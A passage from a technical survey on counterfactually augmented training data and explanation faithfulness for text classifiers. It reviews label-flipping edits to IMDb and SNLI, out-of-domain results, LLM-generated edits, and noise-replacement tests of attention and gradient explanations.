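| Counterfactual Training | The CT model itself | Yes | More than for a Standard model, but only random removals occur in training | One training run with ablated copies |
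| ROAR | New models for each explanation method and level of removal | No | Yes, to the new models | Very high |
| Recursive ROAR | A new model in each round | No | Yes, to the new models | Very high, plus new explanations in each round |
| EVAL-X | A separate evaluator | Yes | Mostly, to the evaluator | One extra model |
| Language-model infilling | The original classifier | Yes | Usually, if the guesses fit | No training, but many predictions per explanation |
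| Masked fine-tuning | The deployed classifier, trained with masks | Yes | Yes, by the statistical test in most cases | One training run, up to about twice as long |
| F-Fidelity | A fine-tuned copy | Yes, by averaging random removals | Mostly, to the copy | One extra fine-tuning run |
| Fluent edits | The original classifier | Yes | Mostly | One editor, plus text generation for each test |

Masked fine-tuning seems the best choice for a small classifier that hasn't been trained yet, because it covers every level of removal and tests the model that will be used. For a classifier that is already trained, the accuracy check that Zheng and colleagues recommend is a quick first step. If accuracy stays high, ordinary removal may be good enough to rank explanation methods.

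None of these alternatives has replaced sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which are still the common tests in Sun's 2026 outline. There are fewer options for large language models used as classifiers, because retraining them takes a lot of computation and, in the 2026 experiments by Sridhar and colleagues, left Llama-3.1-8B with considerable bias on ablated text. Their correction of the model's output scores and the fluent edits of Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh both avoid retraining the classifier. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* mentions an option that takes even less computation, telling the model in the prompt that some of the text is redacted, but doesn't test whether this makes the gaps familiar.

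## How are classifiers trained on texts edited to flip the label, and do they do better in new domains?

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton collected label-flipping edits, hoping that adding them to the training data would help classifiers do better on texts from new sources. It mostly has for reviews and tweets. On sentence pairs, other researchers found that classifiers trained with the edits did no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes did worse.

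### Collecting the edits

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* used workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to edit film reviews from IMDb. The 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, were sampled after the longest fifth of the collection was excluded. Two workers revised each review. They had to flip its label while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

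Without the ban on unnecessary changes, a worker might replace a negative review of a horror film with a positive review of a comedy, and the pair would then differ in genre as well as sentiment. The researchers inspected the revisions over four weeks and rejected about 2% of them. They kept one randomly chosen revision per review, which left 2,440 pairs, 1,707 of them for training.

Workers reversed the sentiment of reviews in many ways. One turned a "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one and put scare quotes around "deep" and "realistic". Another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". When two workers edited the same review, both changed only 25.5% of the word positions that either changed, on average, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. So a single edit probably changes only part of the evidence for a label.

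They also collected edits for SNLI, where each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may follow from it. Workers revised the premise and the hypothesis separately, once for each of the two other labels, so every pair got four revisions. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turns an entailment into a contradiction. Three other workers then checked each label. The training set has 1,666 originals and 6,664 revisions. Workers spent four to five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65, and the whole study cost $10,778.

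### What pairing does to "horror" and "romance"

The first experiments compared classifiers trained on originals, on revisions, and on both. These are accuracies on film reviews for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight:

| Training reviews | SVM on originals (%) | SVM on revisions (%) | BERT on originals (%) | BERT on revisions (%) |
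|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than chance on revisions. BERT's accuracy fell by only about five points, which the researchers attributed to its earlier training on a much larger body of text. Training on CAD instead of the same number of originals lowered both models' accuracy on original reviews by less than two points.

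BERT did much worse on SNLI. After training on 1,666 original pairs, it classified 72.2% of original pairs correctly but only 39.7% of pairs with a revised premise. Training on 500,000 original pairs raised accuracy on the revised-premise pairs to 54.3%, while training on 8,330 original and revised pairs raised it to 64.6%.

A low score on revisions doesn't prove that a classifier relies on spurious features, because edited reviews may be harder to classify. They keep most of their old wording, often including leftover praise or complaints. The SVM's weights are more direct evidence. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), the follow-up to the first experiments, gives the examples of "horror", which was among the most negative words, and "romance", among the most positive, though both describe a film's genre and not its quality.

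Suppose 100 training reviews contain "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. A classifier that knows only that the word is present should then bet on "negative", with odds of 70 to 30. Workers now flip every review and leave "horror" where it is, because a horror film can be good or bad. That adds 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones:

$$P(\text{negative} \mid \text{horror}) = \frac{70}{100} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{70 + 30}{200} = \frac{1}{2}$$

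If "romance" appears in 30 negative and 70 positive reviews and the workers leave it in place, it appears in 100 of each once their edited versions are added. The same balancing happens for every other word they leave unchanged, so nobody has to list the spurious words first. The SVM trained on the combined data gave such words little weight.

If edited reviews have a recognisable style, a classifier could learn that "horror" is a bad sign in reviews that look original and a good sign in reviews that look edited. It would then still treat "horror" as a bad sign in ordinary text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton worried about something similar, and trained BERT to tell original reviews from edited ones. It was right 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The style is therefore partly recognisable, but only a test on new text can show whether a classifier relies on it in this way.

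### From film reviews to products, tweets and local businesses

In the 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. They compared CAD with the same number of unedited reviews. They also tried replacing the human edits with the output of four style-transfer programs, which try to change the sentiment of a text while keeping its content. These are the results for BERT:

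| Test texts | CAD (%) | Originals only (%) | Originals and style transfer, worst to best program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 | 61.8 to 78.4 |
| Twitter | 82.8 | 72.6 | 62.7 to 79.3 |
| Yelp | 86.6 | 84.3 | 77.1 to 84.7 |

The three other kinds of classifier also scored at least 1.7 points higher on every test set when trained on CAD than when trained on unedited reviews, even though CAD contains only half as many different films.

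The ten-point gain on Twitter calls for caution because BERT gained only 3.6 points on the same collection of tweets in the 2019 experiment (82.9% against 79.3%). When the follow-up balanced the labels in the test set, the model trained on originals fell to 72.6%, while the CAD score hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that training on originals biased BERT towards the label that was more common in the unbalanced tweets, which would be a real weakness but a different one from relying on words like "horror". The 2019 experiment also found that CAD did worse in one of fifteen comparisons, by 0.7 points on Amazon reviews, with a classifier built on an older language model called ELMo.

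Style transfer was a poor substitute for human editing. It did better than originals alone in only 8 of 48 comparisons, and four of those 8 involved one weak classifier on tweets, although Kaushik and colleagues write that it often did better. Human edits did better than originals alone in all 48. Having texts with supposedly opposite labels is evidently not enough, and it seems to matter that the edits really reverse the sentiment and leave the rest alone. However, the four style-transfer programs date from 2017 to 2020, and language models have since become far better at rewriting text.

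### No advantage on sentence pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran the equivalent test for SNLI in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,330 originals and revisions, on five random samples of about 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,666 originals alone. They did 20 runs for each training set, varying the settings. The new domain was MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text.

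The median accuracy with CAD was no better than with ordinary pairs. CAD did beat the 1,666 originals alone, so the edits helped, but an equal number of new examples helped at least as much. Huang and colleagues suspect that variety explains the difference. The ordinary pairs contained 60,200 different four-word sequences and CAD only 42,500, because each revision repeats most of its original.

The choice of test may also have favoured models trained on ordinary data. Crowd workers wrote the MNLI hypotheses much as others had for SNLI, and probably fell into some of the same habits, such as using "not" or "never" to write a contradiction. A shortcut still improves accuracy in a new domain if it holds there. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews, which may fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks.

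That can't be the full explanation, because CAD also did worse on a test designed to make the shortcut fail. The test appends "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the right answer. RoBERTa trained on CAD scored lower here than RoBERTa trained on ordinary pairs. It also scored lower than RoBERTa trained on the 1,666 originals alone, so adding 6,664 edited examples made the model worse on this test. On most of the other special tests, CAD and ordinary pairs scored about the same.

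### How incomplete edits can hide good evidence

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. In one example, the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. A worker changes the hypothesis from the two children eating something to them drinking something, which contradicts the premise. Only the verb predicts the label within this pair. The word "two" appears under both labels, as "horror" does in the film reviews, so a classifier trained on the pair learns to ignore it. A classifier that ignores numbers would miss that another hypothesis is false because it mentions *three* children.

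A linear model adapted from earlier work makes the argument precise. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Reliable features $x_r$ have mean $y\mu_r$ and spurious features $x_s$ have mean $y\mu_s$, both with random noise of variance 1. Both kinds of feature predict the label in the training data, so a model fitted by least squares uses both. An ideal edit shifts the reliable features by $-2y\mu_r$, to where they would be under the opposite label, and leaves $x_s$ unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, $x_s$ is then unrelated to the label, and its weight drops to zero.

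Now suppose the editors change only some of the reliable features. The others stay put while the label flips, exactly as $x_s$ does, and their weights drop to zero too. Let $m$ be the share of the reliable signal that the edited features carry, that is, the squared length of their part of $\mu_r$ when $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1. Take as the error the average squared distance from the output of an ideal model, on new data in which $x_s$ says nothing about the label. Working through the algebra gives

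$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6} \qquad \text{error with incomplete edits} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

If the edited features carry three quarters of the signal, training on the edited texts lowers the error from 0.17 to 0.07. If they carry one quarter, the error rises to 0.30. The break-even point in these formulas is $m = 1/2$. Joshi and He give a higher one, $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$ or about 0.77, which doesn't seem to follow from the model as they describe it. The qualitative conclusion is the same with either number.

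To see whether this happens with real text, they sorted the SNLI edits by type, such as replacing a word or inserting one. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns below show accuracy on four types of edit:

| Training data | Word replaced (%) | Words inserted (%) | Number changed (%) | Negation changed (%) |
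|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Originals and word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Originals and insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Each kind of training raised accuracy on its own type of edit and lowered it on the other three, as the linear model predicts. Across the SNLI results, training on edits lowered accuracy in 11 of 15 tests on types of edit not seen in training. A third training set, in which workers had replaced whole phrases, accounted for only two of those 11 drops, probably because it covers many kinds of change.

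Results were much better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Training with one type of edit raised accuracy on unfamiliar types in 10 of 12 tests. One difference from the SNLI experiment is that only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, because RoBERTa had learned nothing from edits alone. The model could still use the thousands of ordinary questions to learn about features that the edits had left out. The harm in the SNLI experiment may therefore be partly due to its training set, in which half the examples were edits of one kind.

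The negation problem has a related cause. Pairing balances the words workers leave alone, but it can strengthen the link between a label and the words they insert. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton list "no" among the words workers inserted most often when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. Joshi and He found that negation words in the hypothesis are linked to contradiction even more strongly in CAD than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that contain such a word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on CAD. CAD also strengthened the link between entailment and hypotheses that repeat most of the premise's words.

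### Looser edits and different training objectives

If minimal edits are too uniform, one remedy is to allow larger ones. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) adapts language models to the opposite sentiment and lets them rewrite a review more freely, under constraints that keep it similar to the original. Adding these texts to the training data improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new sources, and in some settings they worked better than human edits. These results fit the view that variety can be worth more than precision. However, a looser rewrite may change the genre or topic along with the verdict, so the method gives up part of what made the 2019 procedure attractive.

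Joshi and He suggest keeping the edits small but making them more diverse. A language model could fill in different parts of each text, and people would then only have to label the results. They also suggest penalising a classifier for relying too heavily on the edited features.

Other researchers have changed what the classifier learns from each pair. According to Joshi and He, Teney and colleagues added training objectives to CAD in 2020 and improved results on out-of-distribution data. *PairCFR* (2024) proposes contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent texts with the same label similarly and texts with different labels differently. Methods like these can use the link between an original and its edit, while ordinary training treats the two as unrelated examples.

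### Edits written by large language models

A large language model can write thousands of edits for much less than $0.65 each, but the edits are useful only if they really flip the label. Edits used to explain a classifier must change its prediction, while edits used as training data must change the *true* label.

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured the second kind. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, edited texts using two prompting methods. Ninety native English speakers labelled 45 edits for each combination of model, method and dataset. The label had flipped in 42% to 73% of edits to film-review extracts, depending on the model and method, averaging 58%. On news topics the range was 62% to 87%. With 45 edits in each group these figures are rough, but they are far below what a training set needs. With only two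 labels, an edit that fails to flip but is still given the opposite label is a mislabelled example, and about four in ten of the film-review edits would be mislabelled this way.

Many failures are incomplete edits. In one news report about a baseball game, the model changed "batters" to "deals" and "innings" to "quarters" and added a mention of the stock market, but the result is still recognisably about baseball.

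For SNLI, the participants judged that every label had flipped. That is hard to believe, and Wang and colleagues think inserted keywords swayed the participants. The measure is also lenient when there are three or four labels, because any change counts as a flip, even if the new label isn't the intended one. Agreement between participants was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

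Replacing the human judges with a model made the counts of flipped labels less reliable. When Llama 3 70B judged its own film-review edits, it counted 86% as flipped, while people counted 42%. On news topics, model judges usually counted too few. The most reliable judges were models that were unrelated to the one that wrote the edits and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset, but even the best judge was off by 23 percentage points on average. The researchers conclude that the evaluation still needs human oversight.

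They also trained BERT on 500 original texts with and without the generated edits. On ordinary film-review extracts, edits by the two smaller Qwen models raised accuracy from 77.9% to between 78.8% and 87.5%, depending on which model supplied the labels. But BERT had half as many training texts without the edits, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. On edited news items that people had labelled, accuracy fell from 30.7% to between 24.7% and 29.1%.

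In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) use a classifier to check each edit a language model makes. If the classifier's prediction hasn't changed, the language model gets feedback and writes another version. This flipped the prediction for 96% to 100% of film reviews and 44% to 83% of SNLI pairs. However, these figures only measure changes in the classifier's prediction, and editing a text until that prediction changes may produce one that a human reader would still give the original label.

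Their training experiment compares these edits with the human ones from 2019, using OLMo2-7B, a small open model, as the editor. The ranges cover six kinds of feedback:

| Edits added to the originals | Film reviews, original (%) | Film reviews, human-edited (%) | SNLI, original (%) | SNLI, human-edited hypothesis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Human | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
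| *iFlip* | 87.9 to 93.1 | 71.1 to 90.9 | 37.5 to 44.1 | 33.8 to 36.9 |

For film reviews, the best generated edits were about as good as human ones. For SNLI, the generated edits were nearly useless, whereas human edits added 17 points or more. The paper describes the human advantage as marginal, which is true only of the reviews. The classifier trained without edits again had less training data. It was also unusually weak, scoring 50.1% on edited reviews compared with 82.2% for BERT in 2019, which left a lot of room for any extra data to help.

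### When the edits have helped

Sentiment classifiers with a few thousand training texts show the clearest gains in new domains. The method suits sentiment well because words like "awful" keep their meaning across reviews of films and household products, while links between genre and quality often don't hold in a new domain. A few edits cover much less of the evidence when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because the answer can depend on almost any word in either sentence.

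The variety of edits matters even when the amount of data is fixed. Joshi and He held the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, starting with insertions alone. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types, and with all of them CAD beat ordinary pairs. This doesn't conflict with the negative result of Huang and colleagues, who used about six times as much data, because CAD kept its lead only up to about 2,000 examples when Joshi and He enlarged both training sets. Additional ordinary pairs kept adding new kinds of evidence, while additional edits mostly repeated the old kinds. On BoolQ, more edits even lowered the score on questions from another dataset.

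CAD did worse relative to ordinary training data when the starting model was stronger. With BERT, CAD and ordinary SNLI pairs gave almost the same accuracy on MNLI (60.2% and 59.7%). With RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, CAD gave 70.0% and ordinary pairs gave 73.8%. If that trend continues, today's far larger models would gain little from the 2019 edits. But two models are weak evidence for a trend, and both results are for sentence pairs.

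Comparisons between training sets of equal size assume that an edit costs as much as a new example. Joshi and He cite work by Khashabi and colleagues on yes/no questions, in which edits were worth buying only if they were much cheaper than new examples, and an estimate by Bowman and colleagues that the two cost about the same. For film reviews, unedited examples are plentiful. BERT trained on 19,000 of them got 88.3% of the edited reviews right, and adding the 1,707 edits raised this to 93.9% without lowering its 93.2% on originals. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton report no tests in new domains for these larger training sets. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp were measured with about 3,400 training reviews and may be smaller with 19,000.

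## Can edited texts show whether an explanation has found the reliable evidence?

When crowd workers edit a review until the opposite label fits, they change words that matter to the label. In their 2020 follow-up to the first CAD experiments, Kaushik and colleagues asked whether these words are also reliable evidence, meaning evidence that still predicts the label in new domains. They also wanted to know whether explanation methods pick out words of the same kind. Their test works as follows:

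1. Choose a set of words in every training text, such as the words that a worker edited or that an explanation method selected.
2. Replace a share of them, from 10% to 100%, with random words from the vocabulary.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered texts.
4. Measure its accuracy on unaltered texts, both from the original source and from new domains.
5. Do the same again, but replace the words *outside* the chosen set.

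If the chosen words are the reliable evidence, replacing them should lower accuracy everywhere, and most of all in new domains, because the new classifier has to depend on clues that fail there. Replacing the other words should also lower accuracy on the original source, where spurious clues help, but in new domains it should do less harm and may even raise accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues call the test "speculative", and the prediction in the summary of their paper is only for "relative improvements" in new domains.

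### The linear model behind the test

The predictions come from a model with two features. A hidden factor $z$ influences both of them, but only $x_1$ influences the label $y$:

$$x_1 = z + u_1 \qquad x_2 = z + u_2 \qquad y = x_1 + u_y$$

For film reviews, $x_1$ might be the amount of praise and $x_2$ the amount of wording about romance. If expensive films tended to be better and more romantic, $z$ might be a film's budget. The label is a number here, to keep the algebra simple. Let $z$ and the three $u$ terms be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

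A model fitted by least squares gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0. Romance predicts the label, but it doesn't improve the prediction once the amount of praise is known.

This changes if the model receives only a blurred version of $x_1$, written $\tilde{x}_1$, with extra noise of variance 1. The variance of $\tilde{x}_1$ is then 3 and the variance of $x_2$ is 2. The covariances are 1 between the two features, 2 between $\tilde{x}_1$ and $y$, and 1 between $x_2$ and $y$. The least-squares weights are

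$$w_1 = \frac{2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1}{3 \times 2 - 1^2} = 0.6 \qquad w_2 = \frac{3 \times 1 - 1 \times 2}{3 \times 2 - 1^2} = 0.2$$

The spurious feature now gets some weight because it helps to guess what the noise has hidden. No one adds noise to the words of a review, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, and that this has a similar effect.

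The average squared error is 1.60 on new data from the same source. If the link between $z$ and $x_2$ has the opposite sign in another domain, so that cheap films are the romantic ones, the error rises to 1.92. A predictor that uses only $\tilde{x}_1$, with a weight of 0.67, has an error of 1.67 in both domains, which is slightly worse than 1.60 in the original domain but clearly better than 1.92 in the other.

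Adding noise during training moves the fitted weights. These values follow from the model when the test data contain only the original noise:

| Training data | Weight on $\tilde{x}_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Error, same domain | Error, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| More noise on $\tilde{x}_1$ (variance 2) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
| Nothing but noise in place of $\tilde{x}_1$ | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
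| Noise on $x_2$ (variance 1) | 0.63 | 0.13 | 1.61 | 1.80 |
| Nothing but noise in place of $x_2$ | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Noise on either feature raises the error in the same domain. When the link reverses, noise on $\tilde{x}_1$ raises the error far more than it does in the same domain, while noise on $x_2$ lowers the error. The test uses random words as noise to check whether real classifiers show this pattern.

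### Why an edit resembles an intervention

The same model gives one explanation of why CAD can work. If someone sets $x_1$ at random instead of letting $z$ influence it, $x_2$ has a covariance of 0 with both $x_1$ and $y$. The numerator of $w_2$ becomes $3 \times 0 - 0 \times 2 = 0$, so the spurious feature gets no weight even though the model still receives $x_1$ with noise. Workers who edit reviews don't set the sentiment at random, but they produce a similar result by giving every text a partner with the opposite sentiment and the same genre.

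The label can also cause the text. An annotator labels a review after reading it, but a reviewer has an opinion before writing, and that opinion influences the words. Suppose $z$ influences both the opinion $y$ and another property such as genre, $y$ produces $x_1$, and genre produces $x_2$. With all coefficients and variances equal to 1, the weights are 0.63 on $x_1$ and 0.13 on $x_2$ even when the model receives $x_1$ exactly, because a reviewer's words are an imperfect sign of the opinion. Adding noise shifts the weights in the same directions as before. An edit now amounts to changing the reviewer's opinion and asking a worker to write the review that would have resulted.

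Both accounts depend on workers changing only the sentiment. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that edits may fail to make a classifier ignore spurious features if the editor has to guess the context behind a text. Feder and colleagues raise a related difficulty. An annotator who changes where a text comes from has to decide whether its meaning should change too, and if annotators decide by intuition, it is hard to know how robust the resulting classifier will be.

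### Results for film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on the 1,707 original IMDb reviews and treated the words that workers had edited as the evidence. They trained each classifier five times and balanced the labels in the new domains, so that guessing gives 50%. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, after they replaced every word of one kind:

| Classifier and words replaced | IMDb | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
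|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, edited words | −11.1 | −26.7 | −12.4 | −28.4 |
| SVM, other words | −9.8 | +3.7 | +3.9 | +1.5 |
| LSTM, edited words | −17.7 | −21.2 | −9.3 | −24.8 |
| LSTM, other words | −9.8 | +3.0 | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| BERT, edited words | −18.4 | −20.1 | −23.8 | −31.4 |
| BERT, other words | −16.1 | −14.4 | −17.7 | −13.6 |

(The paper's text gives the SVM's loss on Yelp as 28.7 points, but its full results show a fall from 79.9% to 51.5%.)

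The SVM behaves almost exactly as the linear model predicts. Without the edited words, it still classified 76.7% of IMDb reviews correctly, so the remaining words also help predict the label there. They were almost useless on Yelp. On IMDb reviews that workers had edited to flip the label, accuracy was only 17.1%, far worse than guessing, because the classifier had learned from words that workers leave in place, and those words still matched the old label.

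BERT fits this pattern less well. Replacing the other words lowered its accuracy in every new domain, so at best the replacement did less harm there than on IMDb, and whether it did depends on how the loss is measured. On IMDb, BERT started 37.4 points above chance and lost 43% of that margin. It lost 40% of its margin on Yelp, 55% on Amazon and 67% on Twitter, so by this measure the replacement hurt BERT more in two of the three new domains than on IMDb. Replacing the edited words was still much worse, removing between 77% and 93% of the margin in the new domains.

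Small amounts of noise seemed to help BERT. When 30% of the other words were replaced, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 79.2% on Amazon and from 83.7% to 85.1% on Yelp. The theory predicts such gains, but they are poor evidence that the replaced words were spurious, because BERT also improved where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Replacing 10% of the words that attention had selected raised accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews from 87.4% to 93.0%. Either a little noise of almost any kind helps BERT, or the BERT model trained without noise was unusually weak.

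Editing isn't the only way to collect rationales. The researchers repeated the experiment on film reviews in which people had highlighted the evidence, with Longformer, a model similar to BERT that accepts longer texts. Replacing the highlighted words cost 14.0 points on IMDb and 26.4 on Yelp. Replacing the others cost 17.3 on IMDb but only 3.9 on Yelp. (The text calls the last figure a gain, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.7%.)

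The two collections provide 18 combinations of a classifier and a new domain. In all 18, replacing the words that people had marked hurt accuracy more than replacing the other words. Replacing the other words raised accuracy in only eight, and three of those involve an LSTM that performed at chance level before any words were replaced. This is good support for the prediction that replacing marked words does more harm, but replacing the other words does not reliably improve accuracy in new domains.

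### Results for sentence pairs

The SNLI experiment used BERT and sentence pairs in which people had highlighted the evidence. Many pairs have only one or two highlighted words, too few to add noise gradually, so Kaushik and colleagues kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words. No neutral pairs had that many, so BERT classified pairs only as entailment or contradiction.

In many of the remaining pairs, the highlighted words outnumber the others. In film reviews it is the other way round. "All highlighted words" is therefore a large dose of noise for SNLI and a small one for reviews. An appendix repeats the experiment with pairs in which the two groups of words differ in length by at most 30%. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points, after replacing all the words in a group:

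| Test pairs | Highlighted | Others | Highlighted, similar lengths | Others, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −19.7 | −6.2 | −20.3 | −15.1 |
| SNLI, edited premise | −21.3 | −2.3 | −15.4 | −4.4 |
| SNLI, edited hypothesis | −31.5 | −5.5 | −17.4 | −8.4 |
| MNLI, matched | −22.3 | −4.8 | −19.5 | −12.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched | −25.4 | −5.1 | −21.7 | −15.0 |

("Matched" and "mismatched" are the names of MNLI's two test sets, which draw on different kinds of text.)

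In the main experiment, replacing the highlighted words lowered scores more on MNLI than on SNLI, while replacing the other words lowered them slightly less on MNLI than on SNLI. When lengths are similar, this contrast nearly disappears. Replacing the highlighted words then lowers scores by about 20 points on both SNLI and MNLI, and replacing the others lowers them by 15.1 points on SNLI and 12.2 or 15.0 on MNLI. The highlighted words still matter more, but there is little sign that they carry over better to new kinds of text.

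The results for small amounts of noise in the second experiment contradict the theory. Replacing 10% of the other words lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on SNLI and by 6.5 and 8.1 points on the two MNLI sets. If those words were spurious, adding some noise to them should have made the classifier less vulnerable to a change of domain.

For reviews, the difference in length supports the conclusion. Replacing all the unedited words changes most of the text, yet it did less harm in new domains than replacing the few edited words.

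### Words selected by attention and gradients

Kaushik and colleagues then ran the review experiments with words selected by an explanation method in place of the human rationales. One selection came from the attention weights of an LSTM classifier, the other from gradients. These are the changes in points after replacing all the words in a group, for classifiers trained on the 1,707 reviews:

| Classifier and method | Selected words, IMDb | Selected words, Yelp | Other words, IMDb | Other words, Yelp |
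|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, attention | −4.2 | −4.0 | −10.5 | −5.5 |
| SVM, gradients | −10.3 | −7.7 | −8.7 | −1.3 |
| BERT, attention | +2.9 | −14.8 | −20.2 | −26.2 |
| BERT, gradients | −5.8 | −1.0 | −34.3 | −30.6 |

BERT's results reverse the pattern for human rationales. It lost one point on Yelp without the words that gradients selected but fell almost to chance without the other words, so most of the evidence that carries over to Yelp must lie outside the selection. The results for attention look similar. The 14.8-point drop appears only at the last step, when accuracy on Yelp falls from 85.4% with 90% of the selected words replaced to 68.9% with all of them replaced. Accuracy on Amazon doesn't change at that step, so the drop may be a fluke.

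Gradients do better with the SVM. Replacing the other words reduces performance much less on Yelp than on IMDb, as the theory predicts if those words are spurious. But the theory also predicts that replacing the selected words will reduce performance more on Yelp than on IMDb, and it reduces it less.

The results for the second collection of reviews need more caution. The SVM's listed accuracies after the selected words are replaced are identical for attention and gradients at every noise level and on every test set. Two different methods are unlikely to match so completely, so one set is probably a copying error.

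The number of selected words also matters. If a method selects fewer words than people edit, replacing the selected words will do less damage, whichever words they are, and more of the evidence will remain in the rest of the text. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) warns that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can mislead on out-of-domain text, and recommends comparing each explanation with a random one. The noise test could use the same control, replacing an equal number of words at random to show how much of the damage comes from noise alone.

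### A faithful explanation can fail the test

Suppose a classifier relies on the word "horror", and an explanation method correctly marks "horror" in every review. Replacing that word in the training data forces a new classifier to rely on words like "awful", which may raise its accuracy on Yelp. Replacing every word except "horror" instead removes "awful", and accuracy on Yelp drops sharply. The explanation fails the test because the classifier relies on unreliable evidence, even though the explanation describes the classifier accurately.

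An unfaithful explanation can also pass this test. A list of sentiment words from a dictionary would probably do well on film reviews, since "awful" and "superb" keep their meaning in other domains. Someone could present that list as the explanation of any sentiment classifier, including the one that relies on "horror", without running the classifier.

Kaushik and colleagues use the test to ask whether a method has found what they call causal spans, the words that play the role of $x_1$. They don't present it as a measure of faithfulness. The poor results for attention and gradients can't establish that these methods misidentify what a classifier uses, though a reader could easily take them that way. The LSTM behind the attention weights classified 81.5% of IMDb reviews and 71.2% of Yelp reviews correctly. It may well have relied on spurious words, in which case highlighting those words would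 have been faithful to the classifier.

The test also does not evaluate the classifier that produced the explanation. Like ROAR, it involves training new classifiers, which can learn from different words. Here the new classifiers were also different kinds of model, since attention from an LSTM determined which words to replace in the training data of an SVM and a BERT model. The results are therefore at best indirect evidence of why a particular classifier called a review negative.

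A more informative experiment would apply the same explanation method to an ordinary classifier and a CAD-trained one. If CAD makes a classifier rely on more reliable words and the method is faithful, the words the method selects for the CAD-trained classifier should come closer to passing. If they didn't, we would have to doubt either the method or the effect of CAD. Kaushik and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

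### Do the unmarked words contain only spurious clues?

The linear model puts all the reliable evidence into $x_1$, but one worker's edits to a real text usually cover only part of the evidence for its label. Joshi and He accept that the edited words are useful evidence. They regard their own analysis as a complement to the noise test, because the test groups reliable words that nobody edited with the spurious ones. Replacing the unedited words with noise destroys both, so a drop in accuracy in a new domain could mean that those words contained reliable evidence, not that the theory is wrong.

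The noise itself could also cause such a drop. If every unedited word is random, BERT has to learn from a few meaningful words scattered through nonsense, but later has to read normal sentences. An SVM that ignores word order would be less affected, which fits the results.

Later work on training with highlights supports this suspicion. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tried a method that learns to extract the words people would highlight, then trains a classifier on those words alone. The classifier doesn't receive the rest of the text at all, in training or in use. The results for BERT trained on highlighted film reviews were:

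| Test reviews | Complete text (%) | Extracted words only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 85.9 | 90.4 |
| Amazon | 78.1 | 92.3 |
| Yelp | 86.8 | 91.6 |
| Twitter | 70.6 | 68.6 |

On Amazon and Yelp, ignoring the other words helped BERT, whereas replacing them with random words had lowered its score by about 14 points. The two experiments use different film reviews, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, BERT most likely did worse in the noise test because it was trained on nonsense text, not because it lost valuable evidence. If so, the test would penalize large pretrained models more than simple ones.

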